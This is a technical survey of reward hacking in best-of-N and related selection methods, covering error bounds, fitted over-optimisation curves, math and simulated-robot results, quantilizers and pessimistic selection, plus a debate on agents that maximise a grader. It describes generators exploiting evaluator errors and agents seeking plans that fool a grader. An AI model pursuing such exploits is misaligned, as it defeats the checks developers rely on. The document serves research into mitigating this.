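Huang and colleagues ask how much true reward search can guarantee when the only thing known about the evaluator is its average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the generator's ordinary answers. The guarantee also depends on how far search has to move away from those answers. To measure this, they compare search with a better system $\pi^*$ and define the coverage ratio

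$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the generator writes answer $y$, and $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability that the better system returns it. If the better system returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the generator writes them, then $C$ is one divided by the solve rate. A 1% solve rate gives a ratio of 100.

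Their lower bound applies to every selection procedure, with any amount of compute. For each procedure and each attainable $C$ of at least 16, there is a problem on which the procedure's expected true reward falls short of the better system's by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the evaluator errs only on one answer in 2,500, where it scores a wrong answer as correct. Then $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0004$. With $C = 100$, the bound is 0.05, so no procedure given only those two numbers can guarantee to come within five percentage points of the better system. The average doesn't show where the errors are. If they all fall among the 1% of answers that the better system would return, the squared error there is 100 times the average. Search can't detect this, because different true rewards can fit the same scores.

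For best-of-N, they prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$R_{\max}\frac{C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

once N is large enough compared with $C$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The first term shrinks with N because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-N can return a given answer with up to N times the generator's probability of writing it. The average squared error on returned answers can therefore be up to N times the average on ordinary ones.

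A separate theorem shows that performance can fall, which the growing term in the upper bound doesn't prove by itself. For any N, there are problems with a small coverage ratio on which the shortfall of best-of-N is at least of order $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A companion result shows that even a well-chosen N can leave a shortfall of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the general lower bound is only of order $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

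These are worst cases constructed for the proofs. In the rare-mistake example, the second term allows a loss of ten percentage points at N = 10, but the actual loss from flawed answers is only about one. The theoretical results for best-of-N are also better when answers are simply right or wrong. In that case, the ratio $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ can be the same for every correct answer, and best-of-N is then close to optimal if N is of order $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$. For the rare-mistake example, this formula gives about 35, fairly close to the true peak of 44. But a developer seldom knows $C$ or $\varepsilon$ for a particular question, and so seldom knows the safe N. Pessimistic and soft selection are designed to make the choice of N matter less.

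### The shapes the curve can take

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the evaluator by how true reward changes with its score, which is more informative than an average error. They convert each score to a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1 among the generator's answers. The percentile of the answer that best-of-N returns has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as N grows. They distinguish four patterns by whether the true reward rises or falls with the score at each end of the scale.

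| At the lowest scores, true reward | At the highest scores, true reward | As N grows, expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | keeps improving |
| rises | falls | improves, then declines |
| falls | rises | declines, then improves |
| falls | falls | declines from the start |

They call the second pattern "reward hacking" and the third "reward grokking". The rare-mistake evaluator fits the second pattern because its scores are informative except at the very top.

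Their theorem states that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the lowest-scoring half of answers are wrong, the next 49% are correct, the next 0.99% are wrong, and the top 0.01% are correct. Best-of-N then succeeds 49% of the time with one sample, 90% with ten, 10% with 1,000, and almost always with 100,000, so the curve has two turning points.

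The four patterns follow if true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. Even then, the peak can lie below N = 1, so that only the decline is visible at usable values of N. Without that condition, a single observed peak doesn't rule out a later recovery. In either case, a curve that is still rising may fall at larger N.

The top of the scale is also hard to inspect. At N = 1,000, half of the returned answers come from the top 0.07% of scores. A test set of a few hundred ordinary answers will usually contain none that score this high.

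### The fitted curve for reward models

Researchers have known of the problem since early work on arithmetic. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits Cobbe and colleagues with showing a similar effect when a learned verifier selects solutions to mathematics problems.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first careful measurement of how the effect scales. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated the scores from this "gold" model as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they used best-of-N to select answers by proxy score and graded the selected answers with the gold model.

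They plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the generator's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, the divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, or about 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.9 at N = 1,000. The gold reward, measured from a starting point of zero, fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ the strength of over-optimisation. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak comes at about N = 1,400, but the gain would not vanish until N reached about 200 billion. Distance grows so slowly with N that a decline of this form is gradual, unlike the collapse in the rare-mistake example.

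Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so it predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. Like true quality in the length example, the formula is a linear gain minus a squared penalty, and they interpret it similarly. Independent bell-curve error would slow the rise in gold reward but never reverse it, so they attribute the decline mainly to proxies failing on answers unlike their training data.

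Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In a limited test with two generator sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger generator didn't over-optimise sooner. It gained less from selection but peaked at almost the same distance.

The design leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. It also can't capture a generator that deliberately manipulates its evaluator, because the models were too weak to do so. The paper cautions against extrapolating the curves for that reason.

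In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) first prove a limit for a simplified model in which true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. No evaluator can raise expected true reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ at a KL divergence of $K$. At N = 100 this limit is 2.69 standard deviations, slightly above the 2.51 that a perfect evaluator achieves. If the evaluator learned from $M$ comparisons, a second limit grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the lower of the two applies, so more search can't make up for information missing from the evaluator's training data.

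They tested the second limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $N$. With noise-free labels, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in this reward for the smallest proxy and 97% for the largest. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain there. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

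### Mathematics benchmarks

On tasks with known answers, the true reward no longer has to come from another reward model. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems from the 2021 arithmetic work, with several generators and four reward models. With the smallest reward model, OASST, accuracy improved at first and then fell as N grew, while the score continued to rise. The percentage change in accuracy at N = 8,192, relative to a single sample, was:

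| Generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

The reward models are ordered from smallest to largest. With OASST, every generator was less accurate with thousands of samples than with one. With the two largest reward models, every generator was more accurate with the same large number of samples than with one, and in some settings accuracy rose over the whole range of N. A single endpoint can't show whether accuracy was higher at some smaller N, but it shows that heavy sampling doesn't always leave accuracy lower than it was with one sample.

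Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found declines at much smaller N. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the evaluator:

| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

OASST is an old reward model, but two newer small ones also produced a rise and fall on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to unusual answers that the evaluator scores highly for their surface features. They have some evidence for this, since subtracting a measure of unusualness from the score reduced the fall on GSM8K from 7.7 percentage points to 1.5.

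### Robot policies

The same selection rule can choose a robot's next movements. Khattar and colleagues sampled up to 75 short sequences of actions from a model that turns images and instructions into robot control. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for progress and safety, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The robot was also simulated, so they could introduce controlled errors into the evaluator alone. They either added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or made the predicted arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They then scored the chosen actions again in the accurate simulator to get the true reward.

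Some tasks showed clear over-optimisation. In one group of human-safety tasks where the predicted arm was over-responsive, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. In a task that involved handing over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. But the researchers picked these cases because they showed the effect, and the soda figures come from only ten attempts at each N, with successes falling from five to one.

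Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, more sampling still helped. Going from one sample to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% and reduced violations from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate evaluator, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. The flawed evaluators therefore achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

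In a further test, choosing from more candidates led to more unsafe actions that the evaluator had missed. At a fixed set of saved decisions, the researchers discarded every action that the noisy evaluator predicted to be unsafe and chose the highest-scoring action from the rest. The chosen action was in fact unsafe at 95 decisions with five candidates and at 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter safety filter based on the same predictions would not have helped, because the evaluator had predicted that all of these actions were safe.

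## Limiting how hard search pushes on the evaluator

A developer who can't improve the evaluator can still limit how closely selection follows its scores. This is awkward with best-of-N because N sets both the number of candidates and how strongly selection favours the highest scores. Most fixes keep the large number of candidates and control the strength of selection separately.

With the rare-mistake evaluator, best-of-N peaks at 95% when N = 44. Suppose this evaluator gives correct answers (10% of the total) a score of 0.99, flawed ones (one in 1,000) a score of 1, and the rest 0. A rule that is at least as likely to select a higher-scoring answer as a lower-scoring one then can't exceed the precision ceiling of 99%. To do better, a rule needs information that the scores don't contain.

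### Stopping at a tuned N

The simplest fix is to keep best-of-N and choose N well. With rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues recommend N of order $(C\log(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, where $C$ is the coverage ratio and $\varepsilon$ is the evaluator's root-mean-square error. The shortfall is then at most of order $(C\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon))^{1/3}$. For $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, N is about 380 and the bound on the shortfall is about 0.19. Their lower bound on the worst-case shortfall of any procedure is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, or 0.04 here, so another procedure could potentially improve a lot on best-of-N in the worst case.

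Even without knowing $C$ or $\varepsilon$, a developer may be able to measure where true reward peaks. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, starts with a set of answers that have both an evaluator score and a true reward, perhaps from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It converts the scores to percentiles $u$ and finds the N at which expected true reward stops rising, by solving

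$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

For the rare-mistake evaluator, the solution is 44, which is correct. But the calibration set has to contain the mistakes. A set of 1,000 labelled answers has a 37% chance of including none of the flawed ones, in which case HedgeTune would find no peak and set no limit on sampling. The method also relies on the theorem that true reward has at most one turning point. If there are two, the equation has two solutions, one of which is a trough in true reward.

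### Soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson

*Soft best-of-N* draws N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the score:

$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda \hat r(y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda \hat r(y_j)}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every answer in the pool is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. With $\lambda = 5$ and four answers scoring 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the probabilities are 59%, 36%, 5% and 1%. If the first answer is overrated, best-of-N still always returns it, while soft selection returns it 59% of the time.

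With $\lambda$ fixed, extra samples eventually stop changing the result. The rule's output distribution converges to a "tilted" version of the generator's, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\lambda \hat r}$ and rescales. For the rare-mistake evaluator, $\lambda = 10$ gives a correct answer 98.9% of the time with an unlimited pool. This works because the flawed answers score 1, only 0.01 more than the correct ones. If they scored 2, the same rule would return a flawed answer more than 99% of the time.

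Converting scores to percentiles removes that danger because only the rank of an error then matters, not its size. But it also discards the information that made the first result so good. On percentiles, the best $\lambda$ is about 46 and success is about 95%, no better than stopping at N = 44. Khalaf and colleagues show that, with percentile scores, true reward can peak only where its covariance with the score is zero among the answers the rule returns. Up to the peak, higher-scoring answers in that group are still better on average, so a larger $\lambda$ helps.

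*Best-of-Poisson*, from the same work, replaces soft selection's two settings, N and $\lambda$, with one, $\mu$. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, samples that many answers and returns the highest-scoring. When scores are expressed as percentiles, the result is almost identical to the tilted generator. If the two have the same expected score, their KL divergences from the original generator differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson can therefore approximate the tilted generator with little compute, whereas sampling from it exactly is infeasible because the rescaling would require a sum over every possible text. It doesn't make the evaluator's mistakes less harmful. With the rare-mistake evaluator, Best-of-Poisson also peaks at about 95%, using 46 samples on average.

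To test these rules, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt and treated a reward model's scores as the true reward. They made an exception for the top-scoring responses, where they made true reward fall as the score rose. When this change affected 5% of responses, soft selection at the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. Both methods used the same N, so the result doesn't show that soft selection beats best-of-N at the N where its true reward peaks.

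They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs, and used them to select from 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where true reward rose and then fell as N grew, soft selection with a tuned $\lambda$ reached the peak and stayed there. For some reward models the best $\lambda$ was zero, which means ignoring the reward model's scores.

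### Soft selection for robots

Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on their 60 simulated robot tasks, with 75 candidate movements at each decision and ten attempts per task. They tested four degrees of softness for each kind of evaluator error. The table compares the setting they highlight for each with best-of-N. Taking a single sample instead gives 43.8% safe completion and violations in 10.3% of episodes.

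| Error in the evaluator | Safe completion, best-of-N | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best-of-N | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm under-responsive | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm over-responsive | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The gains are modest. Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so chance alone could produce a difference of four points in safe completion. Choosing from four settings after seeing the results also makes soft selection look slightly better than it is. The best setting differed between the three errors, and very soft selection lost most of the benefit.

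Soft selection may also help for reasons other than correcting for simulator error. It safely completed 53.0% of tasks with the under-responsive simulator, more than the 49.8% that best-of-N completed with an accurate one. The score covers only the next five control steps, so even with an accurate simulator it is an imperfect guide to finishing the task, and following it too closely may itself reduce performance.

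The researchers also refitted the evaluator's weights on safety and progress to maximise the true score of the selected movement. In the human-safety tasks where best-of-N had deteriorated, soft selection completed 43 of 50 episodes safely with the new weights, compared with 34 with the old ones. Across the 57 held-out tasks, the new weights made little difference with the over-responsive arm and worsened both safety and completion with the under-responsive one. With noisy positions, the new weights increased both safe completion and violations, even though the fitting had used the test tasks.

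### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule in 2016 that limits the damage from errors without any assumption about what they look like. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the generator's ordinary answers. It ranks them by the evaluator's score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and samples from what remains in the original proportions. An answer inside the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and an answer outside it becomes impossible. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

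$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[c]$$

The inequality holds for every such cost function, including ones the developer hasn't thought of. Among all rules that make no answer more than $1/q$ times as likely, the quantilizer also has the highest expected score.

Suppose each flawed answer from the rare-mistake generator does $1,000 of damage and other answers do none. The expected damage from an ordinary answer is then $1.

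| Rule | Correct | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 10% | $1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 99% | $10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 90% | $100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1% | 0% | $1,000 |
| Best-of-N, N = 44 | 95% | $43 |
| Best-of-N, N = 10,000 | less than 0.01% | almost $1,000 |

The quantilizer's damage equals the bound in every row because the flawed answers all rank at the very top. A system can approximate the rule by drawing N answers and returning one of the top $qN$ at random. The factor of $1/q$ then holds for any N, whereas the factor for best-of-N is N.

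The usefulness of the bound depends on how rarely the trusted distribution produces catastrophic actions. If one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1% may choose a catastrophic action one time in a thousand. The benefit is also limited, because a correct answer becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely. If the generator solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q$ = 1% solves it at most 1% of the time. If a system applies the rule separately to each step of a solution, the factors multiply, so three steps at $q$ = 10% can make a bad sequence 1,000 times as likely.

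### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed an algorithm whose worst-case shortfall matches their lower bound, apart from constants. InferenceTimePessimism has a setting $\beta$ that controls caution separately from N, and works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold $\tau$ at which the average of $\max(0, (\hat r - \tau)/\beta)$ over the pool equals 1. A smaller $\beta$ gives a higher threshold.
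3. Take fresh answers one at a time. Reject any that score below $\tau$, and accept each of the others with probability $(\hat r - \tau)/(R_{\max} - \tau)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If none of N answers passes, return one more ordinary sample.

With the rare-mistake evaluator and $\beta = 0.01$, the threshold is about 0.89. The algorithm accepts 91% of correct answers and every flawed one, so it returns a correct answer 98.9% of the time and needs about 11 attempts.

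An answer's chance of acceptance rises linearly above the threshold, whereas in soft selection its weight rises exponentially. Linear acceptance can make an answer at most about $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as before. Exponential weights with the same $\beta$ ($\lambda = 1/\beta$) can make it up to $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ times as likely. For $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are 10 and about 22,000.

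Once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes all three terms equal. With $C = 16$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee is then of order 0.04, compared with 0.19 for best-of-N. Achieving this takes more sampling, about 4,200 answers instead of 380, ignoring constants. Some of the extra sampling is unavoidable, because any algorithm that achieves the best possible guarantee needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples.

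N doesn't appear in the bound, which is why Huang and colleagues call the algorithm "scaling-monotonic". Performance can't fall below the bound as N grows, but it can still decline if it starts above it. The best $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, so a developer still has to tune $\beta$.

Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each setting and compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N at N = 8,192. When the algorithm accepted nothing, they fell back on best-of-N instead of an ordinary sample. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample from Phi-3-Mini, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N second. The MMLU questions are multiple-choice and cover mathematics and chemistry.

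| Benchmark | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +21.1 / +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.4 / +3.3 | +18.4 / +15.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

Only the first difference, for the weakest reward model on GSM8K, is clearly larger than the margins of error. There the algorithm prevented the loss but gained almost nothing over a single sample. Huang and colleagues also tuned $\beta$ but not N for this comparison. They suspect that the two methods perform similarly because answers in these benchmarks are either right or wrong, the case in which best-of-N is already near its theoretical best. They expect a larger gap on tasks such as grading whole proofs, which they didn't test.

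### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat answers with the same score alike. Yu and colleagues add information about the answer itself. Their method, *caution*, lowers the score of answers that a small network predicts poorly. It reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting states it can't yet predict.

The network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations at one layer, using ordinary answers that the generator wrote to training problems. This needs prompts but no labels. Its predictions are good for answers like those it trained on and worse for unusual ones, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity, $\alpha$. The system then returns the answer with the highest value of

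$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Computing the penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model again. Yu and colleagues prove that caution's advantage over best-of-N grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log N}$ in a simplified linear model. They acknowledge that the proof relies on strong assumptions.

They trained the penalty only on GSM8K and tested it on three benchmarks with the OASST reward model. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

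| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution at its best N was more accurate than the reward model at its best N, a gain that stopping the search earlier could not have produced by itself. However, the paper's headline improvement of 15.5% compares caution's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the relative improvement is about 13%.

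On the other two benchmarks, the best rule did not use the reward model. Yu and colleagues conclude that the reward model becomes misleading on problems much harder than those it was trained on. The result also means that the penalty both restrains the evaluator and acts as a second evaluator, which favours answers resembling the generator's usual output.

In their examples, the prompt asked for the final answer in a fixed format. Caution moved a long, wrong solution that ignored the format from 1st place out of 1,000 to 996th, and a short, correct one that followed it from 976th to 1st. Some of the gain may therefore come from following the format rather than from better mathematics. Caution would also penalize a correct but unusual answer as much as a wrong one.

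The results depend on what the network predicts and how large it is. When it predicted random features instead of the reward model's own, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%. A larger network predicted the activations more accurately but worked less well, because it also predicted them well for unusual answers.

### Alex Turner's case against maximising a grader

In 2022, AI alignment researcher Alex Turner considered an extreme case: an agent whose goal is to find the plan that a grader rates most highly. The developer wants diamonds, so the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. If some plan would fool the grader into an enormous estimate, that plan meets the agent's goal better than any genuine plan for making diamonds. A more capable agent is more likely to find it. In Turner's view, such an agent is aligned with the evaluations rather than with diamonds, and making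 the grader smarter is unlikely to help. He estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent, and a 90% chance even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

Turner's claim is about what an agent is trying to do. He doesn't object to graders that supply rewards during training, or to someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that seems best. To show the alternative, he imagines a mother who can choose what her son cares about. One version of the boy wants to do whatever she would judge to be hard work, so he gains by deceiving her. The other wants to work hard, and on his way into school he notices that talking about video games with his friends will distract him in class, so he finds an excuse to leave. He predicts and compares outcomes, but he never looks for the plan that would get the highest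 rating. Turner adds that an agent which reflects on its own thinking would avoid searching for plans likely to fool its own judgement, because being fooled would keep it from getting what it wants.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted the warning about graders but asked what the alternative was and why it would be safer. Somebody has to give the boy his values, and may give him the wrong ones. He might come to value difficult challenges instead, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. A developer who mistakenly rewards pictures of diamonds may produce an agent that pursues pictures of diamonds just as effectively. On this view the problem moves from the agent's search to its training, where the developer must find the errors in the agent's values before the agent acts on them. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only robust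 enough that this particular agent can't exploit its errors.

Turner replied that flaws in an agent's values matter less than flaws in a grade that the agent maximises. An agent with a slightly weaker tendency to make diamonds still makes diamonds, whereas one overrated plan can decide the outcome of an exhaustive search. Shah answered that the danger comes from values aimed at the wrong thing, not from incomplete values. Another participant argued that both designs face the training problem and that maximising a grader adds a second problem. Shah thought the two problems were versions of the same one and would need much the same tools.

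Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argued that Turner's real objection was to simple graders that never change, can't mark a plan down for seeming suspicious, and have to evaluate plans from an enormous space. An agent with its own values may also find something its developer would consider a loophole but the agent considers a clever way to get more diamonds. Turner later blamed much of this disagreement on unclear writing, and specified that he meant agents that optimise mainly or only the grader's output.

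Turner's argument holds for unlimited search. If a fixed grader rates some bad plan above every good one, a search that finds the highest-rated plan will return a bad one, just as best-of-N does with the rare-mistake evaluator when N is very large. Softer selection doesn't solve this in general because, as one participant pointed out, an agent that sees a vast difference in score between two options will almost always choose the higher. But how often graders contain such errors, and how much search it takes to find them, are empirical questions, and Turner's percentages are personal estimates. The schoolboy story shows that an agent could conceivably plan without maximising a grade, but it doesn't show that anyone can train an agent to do so reliably.

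Shah's reply establishes that a fair comparison must include the training of both kinds of agent, but not that the two risks are equal, and he said he found it unclear which design was better. He also noted that considering only two or three plans adds no safety unless the process that generates them is safe. A quantilizer relies on the same assumption about its trusted distribution. Byrnes shows that the argument against a fixed grader doesn't automatically apply to one that developers keep correcting. Whether correction helps depends on whether developers find the grader's errors before the search exploits them.

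## Game-tree search: when looking ahead corrects the evaluator

Best-of-N and its softer variants score only finished answers, whereas a game program can apply its evaluator to positions several moves ahead. In Go, looking ahead greatly increases playing strength. But in some artificial games it makes decisions worse, and some evaluator errors remain even after millions of look-ahead evaluations.

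### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that DeepMind trained entirely on games against itself. Its neural network has two outputs. The policy output, which acts as the generator, gives a probability for each possible move. The value output, which acts as the evaluator, estimates who will win as a number from −1 to 1.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared several versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds per move (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). One entrant used AlphaGo Zero's network without search and always played the move with the highest policy probability.

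| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

On this scale, a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning. If that relationship held across the whole gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the same network with search.

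The network-only player followed the policy output, so the gap measures how much search improves on the generator's top-ranked move rather than on the evaluator's immediate choice. A closer test would have used a player that looked one move ahead and picked the position with the best value, but the tournament didn't include one. The policy was also trained to imitate the choices of earlier searches, so the network alone already had some of the benefit of searching.

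### One search cycle

AlphaGo Zero's version of Monte Carlo tree search adds the policy output to the selection formula. At each position $s$, the search takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $P$ is the policy's probability for the move and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the standard formula. In an invented example with $c = 1$, a position has had 100 visits:

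| Move | Policy probability | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The search visits C next, even though C has the lowest average value and the lowest policy probability. It follows C to a position that isn't yet in the tree, and the network evaluates that position once. Suppose the value is 0.60. The backup step adds this value to the statistics of every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. C's average rises from −0.20 to 0.20 and its total to about 0.53, so the search visits it again. If later evaluations agree, C gets most of the visits. At its strongest setting, the program plays the most-visited move, so it would play C even though the policy gave it only a 10% probability.

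### What the search adds to the network's estimate

One source of improvement is the rules, which supply exact positions and final results. If a line of play ends in a capture, the program removes the stones whether or not the network predicted it. When a line reaches two consecutive passes, or the limit of 722 moves, the program backs up the actual result instead of an estimate. Few lines searched from an opening position get that far, so final results can't explain much of the program's strength early in the game.

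Unfinished positions can also become easier to judge as play continues. When two groups of stones could each capture the other, the network has to estimate which will survive. Several moves later, one group may be gone, and the network only has to assess what remains. Looking ahead helps in this way only if the evaluator is more accurate at the end of the line than at the start.

The remaining source of the Elo gain is averaging, since a search combines many evaluations and their errors partly cancel. AlphaGo Zero encourages this by evaluating each new position in a randomly chosen rotation or reflection of the board, which leaves the game unchanged but may change the network's output. Silver and colleagues didn't measure how much each source contributes to the gain.

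### How much averaging can remove

Suppose each evaluation has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of the others, and all of them share a bias $b$. If the positions all have the same true value, the root-mean-square error of an average of $n$ evaluations is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, this gives:

| Evaluations averaged | Typical error |
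|---|---|
| 1 | 0.206 |
| 10 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 |

Averaging the first hundred evaluations removes about three-quarters of the error. Averaging more removes almost none of the rest, because all the evaluations share a bias of 0.05, which averaging does not reduce.

Real evaluations are also less independent than this, because positions in the same search tree share most of their stones and the network's errors on them tend to be similar. If the random errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, averaging an unlimited number of evaluations would leave a typical error of 0.081, the same as averaging ten independent ones.

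Shared bias affects the choice of move only when it favours one option over another. If the evaluator overrates every option by 0.05, their order stays the same. But suppose move A has a true value of 0.50 and move B has 0.54, and the evaluator overrates every position after A by 0.05. With one evaluation of each move, the random errors are so large that the program picks A, the worse move, about 51% of the time. With 10,000 evaluations of each, it picks A more than 99.9% of the time, because averaging removes the random errors that sometimes led it to choose B.

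### Minimax pathology

Minimax search assumes that both sides will play well, so it backs up the maximum value at the player's own turns and the minimum at the opponent's. This gives the correct result at any depth if the evaluator is perfect, but with an imperfect evaluator, searching deeper can make the decision less reliable, an effect called *lookahead pathology*. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, trace the discovery to work by Beal in 1980, Nau in 1982 and Pearl in 1983 on artificial board-splitting games.

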